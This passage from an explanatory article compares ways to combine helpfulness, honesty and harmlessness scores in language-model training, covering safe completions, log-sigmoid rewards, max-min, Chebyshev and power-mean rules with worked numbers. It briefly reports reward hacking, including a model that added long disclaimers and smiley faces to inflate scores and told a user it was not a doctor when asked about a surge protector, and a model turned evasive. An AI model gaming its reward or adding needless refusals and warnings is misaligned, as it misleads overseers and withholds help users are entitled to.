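Finally, people compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which response.

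| Human judgement | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe completion (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that were safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Average safety rating, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The safe-completion model also received reviewers' lowest safety rating a third less often than its refusal-trained counterpart, and GPT-5 Thinking received it half as often as o3.

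These are good results for safe completion, but they don't show whether multiplying was responsible. The method was compared with refusal training, not with a model trained on the sum of the same two scores. It also changed the examples in the first stage and gave credit for useful refusals, and that credit alone could explain much of the gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts. Grading violations by severity could have made the remaining failures milder even if the scores had been added.

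With only two scores, an equal-weight sum and a product choose the same answer when one option is perfectly helpful and the other is perfectly safe. If the first has safety score a and the second has helpfulness score b, the sums are 1 + a and 1 + b, and the products are a and b, so the same answer scores higher under both rules. The rules can disagree when both answers are imperfect. For instance, a response with h = 0.95 and s = 0.30 has a higher sum than one that scores 0.60 on both (1.25 to 1.20), but a lower product (0.285 to 0.36). A test of multiplication would need to include many such cases.

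OpenAI has kept the approach, though it has since published less about the reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that all GPT-5 models use safe completions. It credits them for the faster, non-reasoning model's significant improvements over GPT-4o in handling illicit requests. The same model did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although staff who reviewed the exploitation failures judged their severity to be low. The *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same".

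OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still has a section headed "Safe Completions", and its main safety measure is the share of responses and actions that the company's policies allow. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. The section gives results but no reward formula, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still multiplies the two scores.

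### Log-sigmoid rewards

A year before GPT-5, researchers at Google and the University of Chicago had found a way to get something like a product from reward models with negative scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the way such models learn. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is

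σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues choose a reference response for each prompt and call a response "good" on an objective if people would prefer it to the reference. The probability that response y is good on objective i is then

qᵢ = σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(reference))

If judgements on different objectives are independent, the probability that a response is good on all of them is q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. This is an equal-weight Nash product of probabilities. Wang and colleagues use its logarithm as the reward, so they can add the transformed scores:

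log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ

They choose the logarithm because training then multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by the chance that the response is good on every objective, raised to the power 1/β, as in the formula above. When β = 1, Bayes' rule makes the result exactly the distribution produced by sampling from the reference model and keeping only responses that are good on every objective. They therefore describe the sum of logarithms as a logical AND.

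The paper's example compares a response that has a 90% chance of being good on each of two objectives with one that has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw reward differences have the same sum for both. With the transformed rewards and β = 1, training multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by about 1.8, because 0.90 × 0.90 is 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is about 0.45.

The independence assumption is needed because separate reward models don't show how judgements of safety and helpfulness are correlated. The assumption may well be wrong, since a reviewer who finds a response dangerous may also consider it less helpful. If so, the product underestimates the chance that a response is both safe and helpful.

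The method also needs a sensible reference reward. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change any of the comparisons the reward model learned from, so a raw reward of 2 means little on its own. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and used the 85th percentile of their rewards.

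Far below the reference, log σ(x) is almost equal to x, so each extra unit of reward adds nearly one unit to the total. Far above it, the curve is almost flat, so extra reward adds little. The exchange rate between raw rewards i and j is (1 − qᵢ)/(1 − qⱼ). If a response has a 10% chance of being good on harmlessness and a 99% chance on helpfulness, a small increase in harmlessness reward adds 90 times as much to the total as an equal increase in helpfulness reward. If the response is far below both references, the rate is close to one for one, as in a plain sum. The references therefore act partly as weights, because lowering one makes its objective level off sooner and training then concentrates on the others.

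Wang and colleagues tested this by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. Their baseline was the best of nine weighted sums, each with different weights. A response counted as a win if it beat the fine-tuned model's median on both objectives. The transformed rewards produced more wins than the baseline, both with reinforcement learning and with picking the best of up to 191 sampled responses. The advantage was present even when training had changed the model only slightly, leaving little opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward models, so they attribute this early advantage to the AND effect. As training changed the model more, the weighted sum's results got worse and the gap became much larger.

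Success was defined as a logical AND of the objectives, which favours a reward designed to meet them together. A developer who valued a large gain on one objective more than a small gain on both might judge the models differently. Still, the baseline was tried with several weightings, which makes the comparison fairer than one using only equal weights.

In a later paper, *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) replace the prompt-specific reference with a fixed threshold for each objective. The reward grows logarithmically above the threshold and falls linearly below it at an adjustable slope. They applied this transformation only to harmlessness, with a slope of 2, and added the result to an ordinary helpfulness score. Excluding ties, a larger language model judged the resulting 2-billion-parameter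 model more harmless than one trained on a plain sum in 75% of comparisons, and more helpful in 52%.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the steeper slope. With the same slope but no logarithm, the model still won 65% of comparisons on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. With the logarithm but the slope reduced to 1, it became evasive and won only 7% on helpfulness. The transformation was tuned but the baseline kept equal weights, so a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness might have closed some of the gap.

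*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the log-sigmoid transformation with a single reward model. It didn't prevent reward hacking, in which a model's reward keeps rising while its responses get worse. On a standard benchmark, adjusted for length, the trained model won 47.6% of comparisons with the original model. That was much better than the 0.1% for untransformed rewards, but worse than not training. A plain sigmoid without the logarithm reached 70.8%. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should have limits, and the logarithm removes the lower limit. The two methods also used different reference values, so the logarithm may not explain the whole difference. With several objectives, dropping the logarithm would mean training on the product of the probabilities, which they did not try.

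## What happens when only the worst objective counts?

With a product, doubling one score makes up for halving another. Max-min ranks responses by their lowest score, so gains on the other objectives cannot offset a loss on the worst one.

### How max-min ranks responses

Response A scores 0.95 for helpfulness, 0.95 for honesty and 0.10 for harmlessness, so its max-min reward is 0.10. The reward would stay at 0.10 if A became perfectly helpful or if its helpfulness fell to 0.15, because harmlessness would still be the lowest score. A change in harmlessness, by contrast, changes the reward by the same amount until harmlessness reaches 0.95. Beyond that point, helpfulness and honesty are the lowest scores, and more harmlessness adds nothing.

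The exchange rate is therefore infinite for the lowest score and zero for the rest, until another objective becomes the lowest. At response B, which scores 0.60 on everything, all three objectives tie for lowest, so improving just one doesn't raise the reward, but a fall in any of them lowers it.

Max-min correctly ranks some cases that caused trouble for the weighted sum. It ranks the vague, partly wrong reply above A by 0.40 to 0.10, and the better of the two tax answers first by 0.85 to 0.65. But like the equal-weight product, it ranks A above a flat refusal that scores (0.05, 1, 1), because A's lowest score is 0.10 and the refusal's is 0.05.

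Max-min picks the option whose lowest score is highest, even if that score is very poor, so it doesn't set a minimum standard either. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that treating safety as one more objective does not in general guarantee safety, whatever rule combines the scores. They impose safety limits as separate constraints and trade off the objectives only among policies that meet them.

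### Ties and leximin

Response C scores (0.85, 0.70, 0.40) and the vague reply scores (0.60, 0.50, 0.40). C is more helpful, more honest and just as harmless, yet max-min ranks them equally because both have a lowest score of 0.40.

The usual remedy, which economists call leximin, is to break ties on the lowest score by comparing the next-lowest scores, and so on. In ascending order, C's scores are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85, and the vague reply's are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, so C wins at the second step. Leximin never ranks a response above one that is at least as good on every objective and better on one.

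Leximin is harder to use as a reward, because no formula can express it as a single number when scores can take any value in a range. That matters less for training methods that only require a judgment of which of two responses is better. One is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) forms such pairs by choosing the candidate with the highest minimum score and rejecting the one with the lowest, breaking ties by the sum. With two objectives, this is the same as leximin. With three, it can differ. For example, leximin ranks (0.10, 0.50, 0.50) above (0.10, 0.20, 0.95), but breaking the tie by the sum reverses that order.

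### The costs of a worst-case rule

A tie-breaking rule has no effect on max-min when the lowest scores differ, even slightly. Suppose a new response scores (0.95, 0.95, 0.59). It is far more helpful and honest than B, and almost as harmless. Its sum is 2.49 against B's 1.80, and its product is 0.53 against 0.22. Max-min still selects B, which scores 0.35 lower on each of two objectives and only 0.01 higher on the third.

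The rule also depends heavily on the accuracy of whichever grader gives the lowest score. Suppose one response deserves 0.70 on each of three objectives and another deserves 0.55, but the harmlessness grader is always off by 0.2, equally often in each direction. A quarter of the time, it underrates the better response and overrates the worse one. Their lowest scores are then 0.50 and 0.55, so max-min picks the worse response. The sum always picks the better response, since even in this case the totals are 1.90 and 1.85.

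More objectives make the problem worse. If each of 15 criteria had an independent 10% chance of being graded 0.2 too low, a response that deserves the same grade on all of them would get a reward 0.2 too low about 79% of the time.

A badly scaled objective can determine the whole ranking. If an honesty grader never gives more than 0.5 and the other scores are nearly always higher, max-min ranks responses by honesty alone. It would rank (0.55, 0.50, 0.55) above (0.90, 0.48, 0.90), where the middle score is honesty, even though 0.48 is close to the grader's maximum.

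An objective that the model can't improve has a similar effect. Suppose a third score rewards citing sources, but the model can't look any up, so every response gets 0.20. If the other scores are higher, every reward is 0.20 and GRPO has no differences to train on. With a weighted sum, the constant would cancel and training on the other objectives would continue. Tiny differences in the lowest score are even worse than none. If two responses score (0.90, 0.90, 0.20) and (0.50, 0.50, 0.21), GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives them advantages of −1 and +1, so the update favours the second response, which is much worse on two objectives.

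An experiment in Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, suggests that a flawed grader can do this in practice. They sampled several responses from a small language model and kept the one with the highest minimum of two rewards, for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o then scored the chosen response and an ordinary one on both objectives, and the chosen response won if its lower score was higher than the ordinary one's. The win rate fell from 54.2% with eight samples to 52.6% with 16. When they selected by an equally weighted sum instead, it rose from 56.3% to 57.0%. They attribute the fall to over-optimization of the harmlessness reward model, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that this reward model overrates. Selecting on harmlessness alone also gave worse results as the number of samples grew.

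### The Chebyshev rule

The Chebyshev rule ranks responses by their largest weighted shortfall from a target, so a developer can correct a bad scale by giving each objective its own target and weight. In the honesty example, a developer could set the honesty target to 0.5 and its weight to 2, leaving the other targets and weights at 1. The largest shortfalls are then 0.10 for (0.90, 0.48, 0.90) and 0.45 for (0.55, 0.50, 0.55), so the rule picks the first response, which is the better one.

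With every weight and target at 1, the rule is max-min again, since

max(1 − s₁, …, 1 − sₙ) = 1 − min(s₁, …, sₙ)

Multiplying scores by weights in max-min would have the opposite of the intended effect. Doubling A's harmlessness score would raise it from 0.10 to 0.20 and make the failure look milder. Doubling the shortfall instead raises it from 0.90 to 1.80, so A loses to the flat refusal, whose largest shortfall is 0.95.

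The Chebyshev weights have the same problem when responses exceed their targets. The shortfalls are then negative, and a larger weight makes them more negative, so that objective is less likely to count as the worst. Developers can avoid this by setting targets a little above anything the model can reach. Li and colleagues take the best average that any safe policy can achieve on each objective and add a small margin.

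Together, the targets and weights set a direction of search. The search can be pictured as a path that starts at the reference point (1, 1, 1) and lowers the scores until the model can achieve them. With equal weights, the path goes through (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). If harmlessness has twice the weight of the others, its score falls half as fast, and the path goes through (0.8, 0.8, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.8). Moving the reference point moves the start of the path. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* that, under mild conditions, the best solution lies on this path, with all its weighted shortfalls equal. The weights therefore describe how a developer wants to divide the shortfalls among the objectives, not how much of one score to exchange for another.

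### Reaching every Pareto-optimal response

When every target is 1 and helpfulness and honesty each have a weight of 1, the winner depends on the weight of harmlessness. A wins if that weight is below 1/3, C wins if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and B wins if it is above 2/3.

If every target is higher than any attainable score, some choice of weights can make any Pareto-optimal response win, which a weighted sum does not guarantee. Each weight is 1 divided by the response's shortfall on that objective. C's shortfalls are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60, so its weights would be about 6.67, 3.33 and 1.67, and every weighted shortfall would equal 1. Because C is Pareto-optimal, any response with different scores must be worse than C on at least one objective. That response's weighted shortfall on that objective is above 1, so it loses to C.

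The guarantee also covers some responses that a developer wouldn't want. Chen and colleagues state it for weakly Pareto-optimal options, which no available option beats on every objective. An option is weakly Pareto-optimal if and only if some weights make it a best choice under the Chebyshev rule. C doesn't beat the vague reply on every objective, because the two are equally harmless. With all targets and weights at 1, both have a largest shortfall of 0.60, so the rule could return either. But an option that comes first without a tie must be fully Pareto-optimal.

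To break such ties, developers can add a small multiple ρ of the total shortfall:

largest weighted shortfall + ρ × (sum of all shortfalls)

With ρ = 0.01, C wins because its value, 0.6105, is lower than the vague reply's 0.6150. An option that is worse than another on one objective and no better on the rest now always has a higher value than that other option, so it cannot win. For a finite list of options, every Pareto-optimal option can still win under some weights if ρ is small enough.

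The extra term again lets gains on other objectives offset a loss on the worst one, but only slightly. With all weights at 1, the gains must total (1 + ρ)/ρ times the loss, or 101 times when ρ = 0.01. Two other scores between 0 and 1 can gain at most 2 in total, so they cannot offset a loss of more than about 0.02.

### A smooth version

The maximum causes difficulties when training has to differentiate through the rule. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* explains that the gradient comes only from the objective that is currently worst, and jumps when a different objective becomes the worst. Training can then swing back and forth between objectives. This problem mainly arises when a developer combines each objective's average over many responses. If the developer combines the scores of each response separately, the usual reinforcement learning update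 needs only the combined score, not the rule's gradient.

Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, called log-sum-exp:

μ log[exp(w₁(z₁ − s₁)/μ) + … + exp(wₙ(zₙ − sₙ)/μ)]

The positive parameter μ controls the smoothing. A sum of n exponentials lies between its largest term and n times that term. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by μ therefore gives a value between the largest weighted shortfall and that shortfall plus μ log n. With three objectives and μ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11. The error reaches this maximum for B because its shortfalls are all equal, so the smooth value is 0.51 instead of 0.40. For A, whose harmlessness shortfall is much larger than the others, the value is almost exactly 0.90.

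The smooth version also breaks ties, because every objective affects its value. At μ = 0.1, C's value is 0.606 and the vague reply's is 0.641. Lin and colleagues prove that if all the weights are positive, the best solution is always Pareto-optimal, so no extra term is needed. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) adapts this result to reinforcement learning.

A larger μ gives the other objectives more weight in the gradient. For C at μ = 0.1, about 94% of the gradient's weight falls on harmlessness, 5% on honesty and 1% on helpfulness. At μ = 1, the shares are 42%, 31% and 27%. The other objectives get almost no training signal when μ is very small, but when μ is large, the rule becomes close to a weighted sum and can no longer reach every Pareto-optimal option. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* therefore adjusts μ during training, increasing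 it when the objectives' gradients conflict.

Lin and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the smooth rule can reach every Pareto-optimal solution if μ is small enough. Any positive μ works if the Pareto-optimal outcomes form a convex front, roughly one with no inward dents. Average scores form such a front when a model can choose between policies at random, since a coin toss between two policies gives the midpoint of their average scores. Li and colleagues use this property to prove that positive weights reach exactly the Pareto-optimal safe policies, whatever the value of μ.

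Smoothing also speeds up training. For convex problems, making the result ten times more accurate takes about a hundred times as many steps with the ordinary maximum, but only ten times as many with the smooth version. In a test by Lin and colleagues on three image-analysis tasks, the smooth rule did better than using a separate model for each task, while the ordinary rule did worse.

### MaxMin-RLHF

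Early work on max-min for language models took the minimum over groups of people instead of objectives. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the concern that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns an average of their preferences. Suppose 80% of reviewers prefer one response to another with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer it with probability 0.1. A single reward model learns a probability of 0.74, which is off by 0.16 for the majority and 0.64 for the minority.

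They turn this into what they call an impossibility result. For any group with distinctive preferences, they compare a model trained on the single averaged reward with the best model for that group alone. The gap between the two, in the group's own reward, is at least a constant times

ε(1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of others. The bound is therefore highest for small groups with unusual preferences.

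The theorem rules out a perfect result for every group, but it doesn't rule out a good compromise. When groups want incompatible things, max-min also leaves some of them short of a perfect result. It can only change which groups fall short, by following the egalitarian principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that society should maximize the well-being of its worst-off members.

Their method has two stages. The first learns a separate reward model for each group without knowing who belongs to which. It assigns each person to the reward model that best fits their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The second stage repeatedly calculates the language model's average reward for each group and makes a reinforcement learning update to raise the lowest average. The usual penalty for moving away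 from the reference model still applies.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested this with GPT-2 on film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of people wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Training on a single reward produced text that was very positive but not short, whereas max-min produced text that was both positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 simulating people from three pairs of groups. The first stage sorted every simulated person correctly after four rounds. On one pair, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but with 42% accuracy, worse than chance, when the other group was ten times larger. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses with those of the original model. Each cell below gives the trained model's win percentage for each group in a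 pair, with the majority first where the groups were unequal.

| Training reward | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min over two learned rewards | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The fairest comparison is with the middle row, since the two learned rewards came from an even mix of people. Max-min did better for all six groups, but five of the differences are under three points and the evaluation used only 50 prompts. No baseline added the two learned rewards, so part of the benefit may come from having a reward model for each group, whatever rule combines them.

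The method takes the minimum of average rewards, so opposite failures can even out, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Applied to objectives, it could favour a model that writes A, a dangerous plan, half of the time and the useless flat refusal the other half. This model averages 0.50 for helpfulness, 0.975 for honesty and 0.55 for harmlessness, so its minimum is 0.50. It beats a model that always writes C, which has a minimum of 0.40. Taking the minimum for each response before averaging reverses the result, and the model that always writes C wins by 0.40 to 0.075.

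### Later work on objectives

Son and colleagues' method, robust multi-objective decoding, applies max-min to objectives while the model writes a response in short blocks. For each block, the language model proposes several continuations, and a second network predicts each continuation's final score on every objective. The algorithm then looks for the weights that would make the best achievable weighted total as low as possible, and keeps the continuation with the highest total under those weights. This is a form of max-min because an adversary choosing the weights would put them on the lowest score.

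A strong penalty for moving away from the original model softens the rule by keeping the weights nearly equal. If the penalty is weak, most of the weight goes to the worst objective. At the solution, every objective with a positive weight has the same expected score, and any objective with zero weight has a higher score.

With 16 candidates per block, the lower of each response's helpfulness and harmlessness rewards averaged 1.27, compared with 1.12 for the same procedure with equal weights. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4o judged the responses. By the measure used in the sampling experiment, the method won 59.1% of comparisons, against 57.6% for equal weights, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,024 prompts. It took less than 5% longer to run. In a test with up to ten objectives, it still outperformed equal weights, but the lowest reward fell for both methods as the number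 of objectives grew.

Son and colleagues also describe a training version, Maxmin-GRPO. For each prompt, it averages each objective's scores over the sampled responses, then uses only the scores for the objective with the lowest average as rewards. This can give a high reward to a response that fails badly on another objective. If the samples are A, B and the flat refusal, helpfulness has the lowest average, 0.53 against 0.57 for harmlessness. A then gets the highest reward, 0.95, although its harmlessness score is 0.10. If each response were rewarded by its own lowest score instead, A would get 0.10 and B would get 0.60.

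Tu and colleagues do take the minimum score for each response. They sampled eight candidate replies at each conversation turn and used a small language model to score them for practical help and emotional quality. They discarded turns where the minimum scores of the best and worst candidates differed by less than 0.25, which should remove many pairs that differ only because of grading noise. They then trained on the remaining pairs with DPO.

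In emotional-support conversations, the lower of the two scores rose on average from 0.37 for the fine-tuned starting model to 0.64. Practical help improved from 0.53 to 0.72 and emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71. In price negotiations, where the starting model was already more balanced, the lower score rose only from 0.58 to 0.66. The method's advantage there also shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that the method helps most when the starting model neglects one of the objectives.

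The same small model scored the training candidates and the final responses, so some of the improvement may reflect quirks in how it scores. Tu and colleagues also didn't train a model on pairs chosen by the sum. Both scores rose substantially in the emotional-support test, so choosing pairs that way might have produced much of the same gain.

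## Are there rules between the sum and the minimum?

The Nash product falls between the weighted sum and max-min. All three belong to one family of rules, in which a single number sets how strongly low scores count.

### The power mean

The power mean of a response's scores is

(w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p)

Here the weights add up to 1 and every score is above zero. At p = 1 the formula is the weighted average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks responses in the same order as the Nash product. As p approaches minus infinity it becomes the lowest score. Values of p above 1 favour high scores over low ones, so people who worry about failures keep p at 1 or below.

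The exponent works by exaggerating differences. At p = −5, a score of 0.10 turns into 100,000 and a score of 0.95 into about 1.3, so the low score makes up nearly the whole total. The outer exponent, 1/p, then converts the total back to the original scale. The three sedative responses, with equal weights, get these values:

| p | A (0.95, 0.95, 0.10) | B (0.60, 0.60, 0.60) | C (0.85, 0.70, 0.40) |
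|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | **0.667** | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| 0.5 | 0.570 | 0.600 | **0.635** |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.449 | 0.600 | **0.620** |
| −1 | 0.248 | **0.600** | 0.588 |
| −5 | 0.125 | **0.600** | 0.490 |
| minus infinity (lowest score) | 0.100 | **0.600** | 0.400 |

A wins when p is above about 0.88, C wins between 0.88 and about −0.62, and B wins below that.

One unit of score i is worth (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (sⱼ/sᵢ)^(1 − p) units of score j. For A with equal weights, a unit of harmlessness is worth one unit of helpfulness at p = 1, about 3 at p = 0.5, 9.5 at p = 0 and 90 at p = −1. The weights matter less as p falls, and in the limit they have no effect.

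The sign of p matters when a score is close to zero. At p = 0.5, a response with two perfect scores and a zero still gets 0.44. At p = 0 or below, a zero on one objective makes the total zero. Negative values of p also limit the total of any response with a low score. With three equally weighted objectives, the power mean cannot exceed the lowest score times 3^(1/|p|), so at p = −1 response A could not get more than 0.30, however helpful and honest it was.

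### Inequality aversion

Economists use the same family to compare distributions of income or well-being. They usually work with α = 1 − p, which they call inequality aversion. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, use this version to combine objectives. They add up

u(s) = s^(1 − α)/(1 − α), or log s when α = 1

over all the objectives, which gives the same ranking as an equal-weight power mean with p = 1 − α. (As with the product and its logarithm, the two forms can still lead to different trained models.)

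The inequality aversion α is easier to interpret than p. If one score is half as high as another, a unit of the lower score counts 2^α times as much as a unit of the higher one. A wins only when α is below 0.12, so that a unit of the lower score counts less than 9% more. B wins only when that unit counts at least three times as much.

FairDICE trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. It applies u to each objective's average return and maximizes the sum, while learning a weight for each objective. At the solution, each weight equals the slope of u at that objective's average return. When α = 1, the slope is 1 divided by the return, so objectives with low returns get large weights.

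In a small test, an agent moved through a grid of four rooms with three goals, each a separate objective. The training data came from 300 runs by an agent that moved at random. Training on the plain sum produced an agent that favoured the nearest goal. With α = 1, the agent visited all three goals about equally often, and its total return was about 5% lower than with the plain sum. An index of evenness, which is 1 when all returns are equal, rose from 0.500 to 0.996.

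Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, repeated the experiments. In the small grid tasks, they confirmed that a higher α gives more even returns and a slightly lower total. In the larger simulated-robot tasks, they found a programming error that gave every recorded action the same weight, so the published results for those tasks came from an agent that simply imitated its data. The original researchers confirmed the error. With it fixed, the method did clearly better than imitation on one dataset, but it was very sensitive to the strength of a penalty that kept the agent close to the data, and most settings did worse than imitation. When 80% of the recorded visits in the four rooms were to one goal, α = 1 made the agent's behaviour more even but did not fully correct the imbalance.

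### A separate curve for each objective

The power mean applies the same p to every objective, so with equal weights it is as strict about unhelpfulness as about harm. For example, the flat refusal scores (0.05, 1, 1). When p is below about 0.73, the power mean ranks the dangerous plan A higher than the refusal. When p is above that value, it ranks the refusal higher than both A and the cautious answer B. A developer might reasonably want B first, then the refusal, then A, but no value of p gives that order.

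The developer can get it by transforming each score with its own curve before adding:

w₁f₁(s₁) + w₂f₂(s₂) + … + wₙfₙ(sₙ)

The curve can be a logarithm, as in the Nash product, or the log-sigmoid described earlier. The total is still a weighted sum, but of transformed scores. One unit of score i is now worth wᵢfᵢ′(sᵢ)/(wⱼfⱼ′(sⱼ)) units of score j, where f′ is the slope of the curve. How heavily severe failures count therefore depends on how steep the curve is at low scores.

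Suppose that harmlessness counts nine times as much below 0.5 as above it, and helpfulness counts three times as much below 0.3. Honesty stays as it is, and every weight is 1. The totals are then 1.80 for B, 1.55 for the refusal, 1.15 for C and −1.20 for A. These curves also rank any response at 0.10 on harmlessness below any response at 0.40, while still ranking the better of the two safe tax answers first, which no constant weight could do. Falling from 0.40 to 0.10 lowers the total by 2.7, and the other two objectives can raise it by at most 2.6. Both tax answers are above 0.5 on harmlessness and 0.3 on helpfulness, so their scores add up unchanged, and the better one totals 2.75 against 2.25.

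Maura-Rivero and colleagues took their curve from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how a person benefits from a good such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra piece adds less. The benefit of another piece falls towards zero when there is plenty, and grows without limit as the supply runs out. For a reward r with threshold τ, their transformation is

f(r) = [(r − τ + 1)^(1 − γ) − 1]/(1 − γ) above the threshold, and k(r − τ) at or below it

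The number γ controls how quickly gains level off, as α does, and k is the slope of the penalty. At γ = 1 the upper part is log(r − τ + 1). With the values used for harmlessness (γ = 1, k = 2 and τ = 0), raising a reward from −3 to −2 adds 2 to the total, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.22.

The lower part is a straight line, so it doesn't meet the last Inada condition. Two units of helpfulness make up for one unit of harmlessness, however dangerous the response already is. In that region the rule is a weighted sum with double the weight on harmlessness, and enough helpfulness can still outweigh a severe failure.

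The judge called more than half of the harmlessness comparisons a tie, so the 75% win rate reported earlier falls to 61% if each tie counts as half a win. The model trained on the plain sum had learned habits such as adding long disclaimers to raise its harmlessness score and smiley faces to raise its helpfulness score. In one example, it said it was not a doctor when asked how to check a surge protector. The examples suggest that the transformation reduced this behaviour, but the experiment covered only one small model, and the judge came from the same family of models.

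### Gates

A gate cuts a response's total sharply when one score falls below a threshold. For example, a developer could add up the scores but give a reward of zero to any response with a harmlessness score below 0.3. A then gets zero and C wins with 1.95. If the threshold is 0.5, C fails too and B wins.

Such a gate has two weaknesses. Responses just above and just below the threshold get very different rewards, so a small grading error can decide the outcome. And all failing responses get the same reward, so a model that always fails cannot learn to fail less badly. A simple remedy for the second weakness is to subtract a fixed amount from the total of any failing response. If that amount is larger than the other scores could make up, a failing response always loses to a passing one, but the less dangerous of two otherwise identical failures still earns more. This makes the gate a special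 case of a transformed score, in which the curve jumps at the threshold.

The size of the deduction matters under GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation. With a threshold of 0.3 and a deduction of 3, the advantages are about −1.41 for A, +0.65 for B and +0.76 for C. With a deduction of 30, B gets +0.70 and C gets +0.71, so the update hardly distinguishes between the two acceptable responses.

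Researchers compared thresholds with smooth curves on toy problems before either was common in language model training. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, wanted a compromise between max-min and the sum. They gave three reasons to prefer a curve over a threshold. A developer may not know the right threshold in advance, people's concern for an objective probably fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed point, and a curve may be closer to how people treat risk. Their main proposal, called SFELLA, transforms each objective's value x by

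f(x) = log(x + 1) for gains, and 1 − exp(−x) for losses

They tested it in four small grid worlds where an agent had a task to finish and side effects to avoid. In one, the agent carried bottles along a corridor. When it held two bottles, at each step it had a 10% chance of dropping one, which broke permanently. The rival method maximized the side-effect score up to a threshold and only then optimized for the task.

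Both methods eventually performed equally well with the breakable bottles, but SFELLA learned faster over the 5,000 practice runs. The agent with the threshold sometimes stopped making progress. Early in training it still took many random actions, so every action that would have finished the task seemed too likely to violate the safety threshold.

The curve's weakness was its sensitivity to the scale of the rewards. In follow-up experiments, the three researchers multiplied one objective's rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100. They expected the threshold to be the more fragile method, but the results were mixed. When they rescaled the side-effect rewards, SFELLA did better in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2. In a box-pushing task, it did worse than the threshold even at the original scale.

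Under the formula, a gain of about 4.6 on one objective offsets a loss of 1 on another, but a loss of 2 requires a gain of 594, and a loss of 3 requires nearly 200 million. Halving the size of the units turns a loss of 1 into a loss of 2, so a rule that made trade-offs now almost never does. The power mean doesn't have this problem, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves its ranking of the options unchanged.

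### When the right p is uncertain

All of these rules require the developer to pick some numbers. Two lines of research try to make the choice of p matter less.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, consider groups of users with different weights and different values of p. They represent what a group wants as the region of average scores whose power mean reaches some target. The method finds the point in that region nearest to the model's current averages. The gap on each objective becomes its weight in an ordinary weighted sum, so the objectives furthest behind count most. Training on that sum gives a new model, and the process repeats. With several groups, the method aims for the overlap of their regions, so the groups don't have to agree on p, provided that some model can satisfy them all.

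They tested this with Llama 2 7B, an open language model, on harmlessness combined with either helpfulness or humour. In each of the seven rounds, they combined the probabilities of models already trained on single objectives instead of retraining the model. With p = 0.5, their method came closer to the target than three alternatives in nine of ten settings. But some margins were tiny, and the two alternatives based on weighted sums were not designed to reach that target. The third alternative trained directly on the power mean and usually did worst, probably because it replaced negative rewards with zero, which left the model with too little to learn from.

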